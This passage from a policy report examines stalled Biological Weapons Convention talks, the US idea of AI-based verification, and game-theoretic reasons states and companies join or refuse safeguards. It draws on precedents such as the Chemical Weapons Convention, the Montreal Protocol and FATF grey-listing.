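He has had more success with amendments proposed by a single state. In December 2025, at Canada's suggestion, he began to drop any amendment that no other delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told members. Dropping these amendments stops a lone state from adding words to the report, but it cannot make that state accept the words that everyone else wants.

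Even if the working group adopts a text, the group can only make recommendations, and the Review Conference due in 2027 could reopen the text. Meyer wants that conference to put some measures into effect immediately, because any it sends for further study might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

### What they disagree about

The oldest dispute is over access to technology. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals of export licences, and some delegations argue that such refusals break Article X. Exporting countries insist on their right to decide for themselves whether a shipment might help someone make a weapon. National rules that restrict exports usable for weapons, known as transfer controls, were still deeply contested after the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

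Economic sanctions, which BWC diplomats call "unilateral coercive measures", divide members along similar lines. India and Norway are jointly seeking a compromise, but in August one of the facilitators saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Delegations even argued over whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited under the Convention". CBW Events describes the opposing camps but does not list their members. Any future licensing rule for biological design tools would become part of this dispute.

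Members broadly accept that there should be more talks on verification but disagree about what the talks may produce. China called in November 2025 for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Delegations that insist on binding rules say verification cannot be effective without them, while others want to combine a binding core with voluntary measures. In August, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding".

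States also disagree about the scope of the talks. In February the United States proposed limiting them to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Many delegations resisted. Some want verification to also cover Article X, which would mean checking whether states share technology. Others pointed out that other articles contain prohibitions too.

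Members disagree about funding, including who would contribute and whether contributions should be voluntary. Early plans for a cooperation fund had every member paying a share, but India recalled that members had moved to voluntary donations while seeking consensus. Canada and Sweden said they had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund, whereas South Africa said its financial rules made a fixed share easier to pay. The European Union would be a likely donor but is not a member of the BWC, and the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. Large donors would get observer seats, but Russia opposes letting observers address BWC meetings.

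Members are negotiating the consensus rule. Some regard it as the foundation of multilateral work, while others object that it gives each state a veto. Members also disagree about whether their annual meeting may make decisions or must leave all substantive ones to the Review Conference, held every five years. One proposal would let the chair of the science body suggest a temporary group, which would go ahead unless a member objected in writing. A single state could still block the group, but only by openly opposing a scientific study.

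The August session ended with these results.

| Subject | Provisionally approved | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers and sanctions | A paragraph recalling earlier understandings on limits to transfers | One of its sub-paragraphs |
| Confidence-building reports | The whole section | – |
| Verification talks | Almost all of the list of subjects | The last few items |
| Cooperation fund | Most of the surrounding text | Money from non-members and the role of donors |
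| Science body | Yearly reports, the choice of topics, replacement of committee members | Whether it must work by consensus |
| Annual meeting | That it will continue | Whether it can take decisions |

### Iran, Russia and the United States

CBW Events concludes that a few delegations are holding up a package that the vast majority would accept. This conclusion rests partly on private conversations, and diplomats tend to blame others for delay, but delegations' conduct in open meetings mostly supports it.

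Iran and Russia object most often, in different ways. Iran objects mainly on substance. It wants members to treat all seven topics equally, and by blocking consensus it considerably weakened the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. In December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

Russia relies more on procedure. In December 2024, members were close to calling a Special Conference for 2025 that would have created the science and cooperation bodies early. Russia stopped the plan by announcing its own interpretation of the working group's mandate. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, then signed a paper with a different interpretation, but it did not change the outcome.

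A year later Russia blocked the annual meeting. Members had planned to meet from 15 to 17 December 2025, but Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part, as it had in the two previous years. Without agreed rules, members could not adopt the agenda or discuss anything of substance. The chair suspended the meeting for 90 minutes of consultations, then announced that it would deal only with procedure. It closed the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia.

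Russia's aims are harder to determine. Its delegates spoke more often than any others at the working group's session that month, but CBW Events could not tell whether they cared about the details or were trying to use up the time. Russia has demands of its own, including a proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad. Shortly before the August 2026 session, Russian and Iranian ministers announced closer cooperation in international forums, naming the BWC.

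The United States, which ended the 2001 negotiations, has also stood apart from the majority. In August it was the only delegation to oppose money from non-members, and CBW Events suggested this might reflect a change in national policy. It alone refused a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also asked members to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it had supported in 2022. These points have little to do with preventing an attack, but under the consensus rule a minor objection can delay the report as effectively as a major one.

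### The US proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised almost everyone after two decades of US reluctance. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested negotiating it into international agreements.

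Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan. The details were supposed to come in Geneva on 15 December, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event. According to its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would cover how AI could contribute to "implementation, verification, and enforcement".

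The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post by an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, reports that DiNanno said AI could help states compile their yearly reports, flag research that might be a problem, monitor supply chains and detect outbreaks early. He also said AI could help investigators trace an attack, and could improve synthesis screening, which checks orders for DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. His last paragraph mentioned verification but not AI.

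The Trench concludes that the speech had no concrete verification concept behind it. The United States submitted no working paper, and its officials avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it. Most of the uses that DiNanno listed would help governments with their domestic duties but would not show them whether another government was cheating.

Writing shortly before the Geneva event, Fluegel agreed that AI could not fill the gap by itself but thought the details mattered less than the president's attention. Members could build on that attention by proposing projects that suited him, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries, which would give the United States an export market and meet some of the demand for technology under Article X. Responsible Statecraft hoped that Washington and Moscow could separate the subject from the war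 in Ukraine, and treated the December meetings as a test of whether they would.

Most of the evidence counts against the hopeful reading. Russia blocked the annual meeting on the day DiNanno spoke, less than three months after Peskov's praise. In 2026, the US interventions on verification that CBW Events recorded were about legal status and scope, not AI. In favour of the hopeful reading, the United States now takes part in planning talks on verification, a subject it had resisted for years. That change is modest, and AI may have had little to do with it.

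### What a flag can and cannot prove

AI could still be useful to the BWC. By 9 December 2025, 117 members had sent in that year's confidence-building reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, a record for the sixth year running. Software could help the other governments complete theirs. It could also translate the reports, compare them from year to year and check them against scientific papers and purchasing records. For example, a program could find in minutes that a government had left out a laboratory whose staff had published a dozen articles, an omission an analyst might miss.

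Finding an anomaly is much easier than interpreting it. Suppose a program monitors 10,000 laboratories, five of which secretly work on weapons. It correctly flags 90% of those five and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. On average, it would produce four or five correct flags and about 100 false ones, so a government that accused every flagged laboratory would be right less than one time in 20. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.

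More accurate software would reduce the false alarms but would not establish a state's intent, on which Article I depends. A state that buys large fermentation tanks and studies a dangerous bacterium may be making a vaccine, preparing its defences or building a weapon, and its purchases and publications could look the same in all three cases. Somebody would have to question staff, examine records and take samples to find out which, and the BWC has no inspectors.

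A state under suspicion could also reject the software. CBW Events asks whether a shared system might leak classified information from its training data, and whether governments would trust results that nobody can explain. Trust would be especially difficult if the system came from the United States and the accused state was a US rival. A government could also leave anything it wanted to hide out of the records that the software reads.

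### Ways round a veto

The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting on 14–16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that many states would not want to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing.

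If the December talks fail, members could take the draft to the 2027 Review Conference. The conference has the authority to create the new bodies, and deadlines sometimes produce compromises that years of talks have not. But it also works by consensus in practice, so any state that blocked the working group could block the conference too. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme and passed the job to the next annual meeting, which succeeded. Russia's repeated blocks make this fallback less promising now.

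BWC members make decisions by consensus out of custom, and the treaty's text does not require it. Under Article XI, any member may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of members accept it and binds only those that do. This means 95 of the 189 members could bring a verification system into force among themselves over Russia's or Iran's objection, but they could not send inspectors to either country. Governments might also hesitate to create two classes of membership in a treaty whose main strength is that almost every country accepts the same ban.

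States can take voluntary measures without anyone's permission. Germany and Georgia, among others, have invited foreign experts to visit their laboratories, and a willing group of states could make such visits routine. The group could also fund its own scientific panel on AI and biology instead of waiting for the BWC's. This work could start within months and would provide experience useful for a later treaty. However, the states that cause most concern would probably stay away, and a voluntary visit proves little when the host chooses what to show.

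Some individual delegates have begun to discuss using a different forum, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could set up scientific advice there without balancing it with a cooperation body. The UN Secretary-General's existing mechanism for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks could use that advice. However, the mechanism operates only after someone alleges an attack, so it cannot replace checks on laboratories.

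The old disputes would continue in another forum too. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other countries had asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to review that same mechanism.

A new agreement on AI and biology, outside both treaties, would let its founders choose their own voting rule and admit only states willing to accept its obligations. But companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so an agreement without those two governments would bind few of the developers it was meant to reach.

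## Why do states and companies join or refuse?

No court or police force can make a state join an agreement on AI and biology, or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied pollution treaties with the same weakness. Such treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. Economists have since worked out when that is likely, mostly for climate treaties. Their reasoning explains some refusals well but others hardly at all.

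### Ten states and one safeguard

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten states each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers. Each state that adopts it bears a burden of 3 units. Each adoption also makes an attack a little less likely everywhere, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states, including the one that adopts it.

A state that joins alone gives up 3 and gets 1, so it loses 2. If all ten join, each gives up 3 and gets 10, so it gains 7. Every state prefers the second outcome, but none has a reason to help bring it about, because a state that joins always gives up 3 and gets only 1 more in return. When nine states have joined, the tenth gains only 7 by joining but 9 by staying out, which economists call free-riding.

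States can do somewhat better by making their promises depend on one another. Suppose four of them agree that each will keep the safeguard as long as the other three do. Each gains 1. If one leaves, the remaining three only break even and may as well stop, so the state that left loses its gain too, and all four therefore stay. With five members, each gains 2, but a state that leaves can expect the other four to continue because they still benefit, and it then gains 4 without keeping the safeguard itself. In the basic version of Barrett's model, a self-enforcing agreement has no more than three members, as *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013) recounts. That paper finds that agreements can be larger when countries also trade with each other.

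Penalties can make joining the better choice. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider. A state facing four members loses 2 by staying out, the same as it would lose by joining. Once five others have joined, it does better by joining. If six states start together, each gains 3, and none leaves because it would then get only 2.5. The other four then have a reason to join. But if nobody has joined, nobody can impose a penalty, and the first state to join still loses 2.

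A club is a group of states or firms that gives its members benefits and denies them to outsiders. Nordhaus (2015) found in *Climate Clubs* that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable climate coalitions cut emissions very little. With small trade penalties, a large coalition could hold together. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty whose emission limits lapsed at the end of 2012.

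### When every state is needed

For the weakest-link problem, suppose instead that each of the ten states gains 10 if all of them join and nothing if even one stays out. A state still gives up 3 by joining.

Free-riding is no longer a temptation, because a state that stays out destroys its own benefit. The difficulty is trusting the others to join. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance that the other nine all join is above 30%, since 30% of 10 is 3. If the nine decide independently, a state needs about 87% confidence in each of them to reach that threshold. With 80% confidence in each, the chance that all nine join is only 13%. In a group of 50 states, the confidence needed in each rises to about 98%.

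Governments usually watch what others do before deciding, though, and they can write a treaty so that joining early is safe. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) discusses minimum-participation rules, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. If this treaty required all ten, a state that ratified early would have no obligations under it until the last one ratified. But any state could then keep the treaty from taking effect, much as any member can block a decision under the BWC's consensus rule.

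States that refuse for different reasons can need different responses. A free-riding state has to lose something by staying out, while a state that doubts others will join needs evidence that they will. Punishing the doubtful state would be a waste if doubt were its only reason for refusing.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the harm that penalties do to the states that impose them. A trade restriction hurts importers in the country that imposes it, and the target may retaliate. The table shows how much a state gains or loses by joining, first without penalties, then with penalties that harm only outsiders, and then with penalties that make each member lose 0.5 for each outsider, as much as the outsider loses.

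| Other states already in | No penalties | Free penalties | Costly penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | −2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −2 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

When penalties are costly to impose, joining is worthwhile only after seven others have joined, and a club of six would fall apart. Members would also be tempted to adopt the safeguard but leave the punishing to others, and if outsiders expect that, the threat of penalties won't persuade them to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements. For AI and biology, that might mean one agreement on DNA suppliers and another on model developers, so that a dispute over model developers doesn't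 delay the agreement on DNA suppliers.

McEvoy, an economist, and a co-author modelled costly enforcement of environmental treaties and found that it makes fewer agreements worth having, but those that do form attract more participants.

The ten states in the model are also identical, unlike real states. A small country that makes neither AI models nor synthetic DNA gives up little by joining and adds little protection. The model also assumes that states that join do what they promised. Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation, and nobody has found a reliable way to check compliance in biology. Finally, each state in the model knows what the safeguard is worth, but real governments don't because the evidence on uplift is so thin. A government that puts the benefit at 0.2 instead of 1 will refuse even if it is certain how all the others will behave.

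### What governments say

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He wanted to rely on national sovereignty, and he counted "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that hold back progress.

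The US government held to this position, which Kratsios repeated in New Delhi in February 2026. In September he told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In November President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

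A government may cite sovereignty when its real worry is money, but one vote suggests that the US objection is about more than cost. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel assesses evidence and does not regulate, so accepting it would have cost the United States very little. Washington seems to object to the UN having any say over AI, perhaps because an advisory body could be the first step towards a regulator.

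The US administration supports some international cooperation. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* (2025) reports that US diplomats supported work with "like-minded nations". In June 2026 the administration presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to a group of partner countries and urged them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This arrangement resembles a club, although its purpose is growth and supply chains. The administration would probably resist a biosecurity agreement among chosen partners less than the same text negotiated at the UN.

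Rivalry is a separate reason to refuse, and in the model a single absent rival can outweigh eight members. We can add rivalry to the version with free penalties by subtracting another 3 from a state's payoff for joining while its main rival stays out, because the rival might overtake it. The state would then lose 1 by joining, even if all eight other states had joined. If the rival joined too, the state would gain 2.5. Hürriyet Daily News notes that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China.

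China supports a central role for the UN but objects to US export controls. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, was plainly referring to them when he told the Council in 2025 that countries should stop cutting supply chains and putting up technological barriers. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026) describes Xi and Trump promising more cooperation on AI in November 2026, days after Washington moved to tighten the controls.

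Poorer countries more often fear that a few rich ones will write the rules and keep the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the same Council meeting that a few countries were doing most of the work on both AI and its regulation. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan's defence minister warned against AI as a "tool of coercion or technological monopoly". Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, places the sharpest disagreement over AI's risks between developed and developing countries. A government with this fear may see a demand to restrict biological design tools as a way to protect others' lead in the technology.

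In November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and leaves out military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists the reasons delegations gave. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the UN's next dialogue on AI.

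Most of those reasons concern who drafts the rules, in which forum, and who can afford to attend; few concern the cost of a safeguard. The result also helps to explain why the US prefers coalitions, since Western countries can lose a UN vote.

### Two summit declarations

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain did not, and their reasons differed. The British government said that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The closest the United States came to publishing a reason was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). A stronger text on security might have persuaded Britain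 to sign, but it would probably not have persuaded Vance.

A year later, in New Delhi, both countries signed, as did China. The first list of signatories had 86 countries and two international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, which explains much of this support. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes a text that fitted American policy. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), Kratsios had restated his objection to global governance at the same summit, the day before the declaration came out. The declaration was consistent with that objection because it created no global governance.

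More than 100 UN members were not on the New Delhi list, but they are not necessarily all holdouts. Some may not have attended, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala added their names after the summit. A missing signature is evidence of refusal only when a government saw the text and declined to sign it, as happened in Paris.

The two summits fit what Barrett (2005) calls the trade-off between the depth and the breadth of cooperation. Nearly everyone who is asked will sign a declaration that requires nothing of its signatories, but such a declaration does almost nothing to reduce the risk. The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many governments would accept a duty to test models or screen DNA orders.

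### What companies object to

A company that adds a strict biology filter bears the whole cost, much like the lone state in the first illustration. If it kept the filter while its rivals dropped theirs, it would lose some scientific customers without making the world much safer.

Testing a model before release takes skilled staff and time. The delay may matter more to companies than the expense, because a model's advantage over its competitors can disappear in months. Companies also have both commercial and public safety reasons to withhold detailed test reports, which can reveal how a model works and, for biological weapons, help an attacker. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led a company to withhold a report.

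A law that punishes those who knowingly help an attacker gives companies a reason not to test their models, because a test that finds a serious danger creates evidence of what the company knew. Rules that require all companies to test, and that give some protection to those that report what they find, would remove the advantage of not testing.

Developers of open-weight models may object on principle. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open release keeps AI from belonging to a few companies and lets more people examine it for faults. Many proposed duties also assume that the developer still controls the model after release, so joining could mean giving up open release.

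### A promise that depends on rivals

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised, almost unconditionally, to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a model if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

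Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the first illustration. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those who stopped will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Its new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

That describes the incentives fairly, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is of little use. But the new condition is weak when it matters most. If two leading developers are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, however dangerous they both think the next model is. Leads are also short. According to figures Abiri cites, the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If companies instead promised to pause when named rivals also pause,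 each company's promise could trigger the other's. Somebody would have to verify that the rivals had really stopped, and in some countries competitors would need legal clearance to make such an agreement.

Anthropic has a commercial as well as an altruistic interest in keeping up with its competitors, and its argument for doing so would suit a company that cared nothing for safety just as well. The argument could still be right, but these incentives mean that governments cannot count on companies to keep voluntary promises when competition is close.

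### Reasons to join

Preventing terrorism is the interest that governments share most widely. In the Council's 2025 debate, China asked for a joint response to the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, Algeria wanted new weapons kept away from armed groups, and Britain spoke of chemical and biological weapons in the hands of "malign actors". In September 2026, France told the Council that AI was making expertise in biology and chemistry more accessible. A government that fears an attack at home gains more from a safeguard than it does in the model. If the safeguard is worth 4 at home and costs 3, the government should adopt it whatever other governments do. This is probably why states pass laws on dangerous pathogens without waiting for their neighbours. The motive is weaker in a country that has few laboratories and more urgent dangers.

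Access to markets can reward members instead of penalising outsiders. A benefit of 0.5 from each member produces the same tipping point as a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider, and governments find the benefit easier to defend. The United States already has a benefit it could offer. Kratsios told the Council about a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology to allies and trading partners. He did not make biosecurity rules a condition of buying the packages, but this administration or a later one could.

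Technical help matters most to states that are willing to join but lack the means. Zambia abstained over resources, and China promised the Council that it would provide 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries. In environmental treaties, promises of assistance raise participation noticeably, and monitoring and enforcement clauses do not seem to keep countries away. This counts against the habit of weakening a treaty to gain more signatures. However, states might well react differently to inspections of defence laboratories, which environmental treaties seldom involve.

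A single common rule can be better for companies than several uncertain ones. Abiri, a law professor, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while unclear liability paralyses firms. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a small test of this argument. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, which gives signatories a simple way to show that they comply with EU law. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Both sides wanted certainty but disagreed about whether the code provided it, which suggests that careful drafting could persuade some companies that would otherwise refuse.

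Reputation is a less dependable motive. The United States voted almost alone against the UN's scientific panel, and being isolated did not change its position. A company that sells to hospitals or governments has more to lose from a reputation for carelessness. But outsiders can see a signature much more easily than they can see whether a safeguard works, so signing an agreement helps a reputation more than complying with it does.

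### Does a state gain by staying unregulated?

Abiri disputes the idea, present in all of the arithmetic above, that a safeguard is a sacrifice. He argues that states which drop their rules to win a race damage their own security, because the race rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules badly slow innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. AI capabilities spread quickly, so other countries and groups will soon have whatever a country gains by skipping safety checks. For biological weapons, he expects the medium-term danger to come from small groups that can use the models. A government that has meanwhile abandoned DNA screening and model testing has removed its own protection against those groups.

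Defenders of the AI race reply that strict rules hand the lead to a rival, which would then decide how the world uses the technology. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of the competition. On this view, a country that slows down faces the same dangers with less power to deal with them. A state's own rules also do nothing about a dangerous model published abroad.

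Abiri's evidence is mixed. His figures on the shrinking gap show that leads don't last, but they also mean that a few months' delay could lose one. Much of the research on whether regulation harms innovation concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges, and those may be a poor guide to an industry where products change several times a year. The reply is strongest against broad duties that slow the training of every advanced model. It is much weaker against a check on DNA orders or a filter for a narrow part of virology, because neither does much to slow a country's progress in chips, software or most of medicine. A government convinced it is in a race could still adopt those measures, and would then have fewer attacks to fear at home.

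## What has worked on states that stayed outside earlier agreements?

For decades, governments have used penalties and rewards to bring holdout states into agreements on chemicals, refrigerants, bank transfers and weapons. Several of those agreements now include almost every country. But the states that joined usually had more than one reason, so high membership does not prove that the penalties and rewards worked.

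### The CWC's trade rules

The CWC limits what its members may sell to outsiders. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe a different rule for each schedule.

| Schedule | Example | Sales to non-members | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin | Banned | 29 April 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | Banned, except for consumer goods and products with low concentrations | 29 April 2000 |
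| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use, the amounts and the end users, and promises no resale | 29 April 1997 |

For the first three years, members could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members with a similar certificate. Governments that had not yet joined therefore knew exactly when their importers would lose these suppliers.

The rules mattered in the United States, where the Senate debated ratification in April 1997, days before the treaty took effect. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. Opponents led by Senator Jesse Helms replied that nobody could verify the ban and that the most dangerous states would not join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

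The trade rules gave a powerful industry a reason to lobby for the treaty, even though it would send inspectors into the industry's plants. Other factors also influenced the vote. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the US stockpile in 1985, so ratifying meant giving up few weapons the country wanted to keep. Supporters also argued that a country outside the treaty would have no say in how the OPCW ran it.

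The same doubt applies to the treaty's growth from 87 members in 1997 to 193. More than 30 countries joined after 2003. By then the Schedule 2 ban had been in force for three years, and the OPCW had begun an organised campaign of visits and legal help. Many of these countries have little chemical industry, so help with drafting laws may have mattered more to them than access to thiodiglycol.

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt and Israel both have sizeable chemical industries, but the convention's trade rules have not persuaded either to join. Israel signed in 1993 but never ratified, and Egypt ties its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. For both, the security dispute matters much more than the lost trade. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has spent much of the time since in civil war.

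The trade rules also do little to make members carry out the treaty once they have joined. By July 2024, 128 members (66%) had laws covering all the basic measures and 29 (15%) had no laws covering any of them (OPCW, 2024). The number with laws covering all the measures had risen by six since July 2018, when it was 122 (OPCW, 2019), during six years of reminders and training.

### The Australia Group and the charge of a cartel

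To win over the Senate's majority leader, President Clinton promised that he would be prepared to leave the CWC if other members used its articles on peaceful trade to undermine the Australia Group. Australia proposed this informal arrangement in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Iraq had made them partly from ingredients it bought legally from Western companies.

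The Australia Group's 42 countries and the European Union keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment. Each government issues its own export licences, but when one refuses an order, the others are expected not to fill it without consulting the first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "no undercut" policy and says it stops buyers from shopping around for a willing exporter. The policy directly addresses the weakest-link problem, at least among members.

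Iran and other outsiders have long called the Australia Group a cartel of rich countries that keeps technology from everyone else, in breach of the treaties' promises of peaceful exchange. The complaint is partly fair, because outsiders have no vote on the group's control lists, which also cover equipment for making vaccines. But the group's members give up sales, rather than restricting supply to raise their profits as a commercial cartel does.

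India criticised export-control groups for years, then joined one of them, the Australia Group, in January 2018. Membership gave it a say over the group's lists of controlled chemicals, biological agents and equipment, but India also wanted recognition as a responsible nuclear power and entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It's hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

The group's effect is hard to measure because a buyer who gives up leaves no record. In one known failure, Germany licensed sales of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 1998 and 2011 while it was a member, as its government later acknowledged. Buyers may also be able to turn to China and Russia, which are not members.

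The group already controls some software. In 2021 its members added programs that run DNA synthesisers and can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. They could add biological design tools in the same way, but the controls would not cover tools that anyone can download.

### Ozone: a ban, a delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A state that refused to join would lose its suppliers and some of its customers. The protocol exempted any non-member that could show it was meeting the limits.

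The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave poorer countries easier terms. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed on a fund to pay their costs of switching to substitutes. China and India had refused to join without financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

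Barrett, whose work on pollution treaties explains free-riding, credits the trade restrictions with much of this success. The restrictions punished outsiders and also protected members, because they kept factories from moving to non-member countries and selling back into the treaty's markets. Members therefore had little reason to relax enforcement.

Several other things made ozone an easy case. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were close to having substitutes. The US government expected to gain far more from avoided skin cancers than it would spend, even if no other country acted. The promise of money could explain China's and India's decisions at least as well as the threat to their trade.

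Cheating was also detectable. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later used air samples to trace the source to eastern China. Air sampling cannot detect whether a company has released a biological AI model without testing it.

### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. It publishes two lists of countries but cannot fine anyone. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains the lists. A government on the grey list has serious gaps in meeting the standards but has agreed to a plan and deadlines for closing them. The blacklist names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and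 North Korea.

Any legal force a grey listing has comes from national law, and the listing does not oblige banks to apply extra checks to every customer from the country. Many banks check those customers more closely anyway, because a mistake could get them fined in their own country. Banks impose this penalty to protect themselves, so it requires unusually little from governments.

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that a grey listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of international bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. The two results measure different things, and both are uncertain because the FATF tends to list countries already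 in difficulty, which investors might have left anyway.

Côte d'Ivoire shows how a state gets off the FATF's grey list. The FATF listed it in October 2024. Over the next 20 months, the government strengthened bank supervision, opened up information on who owns companies and prosecuted more cases, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Assessors then visited to verify the reforms, and the FATF removed the country on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

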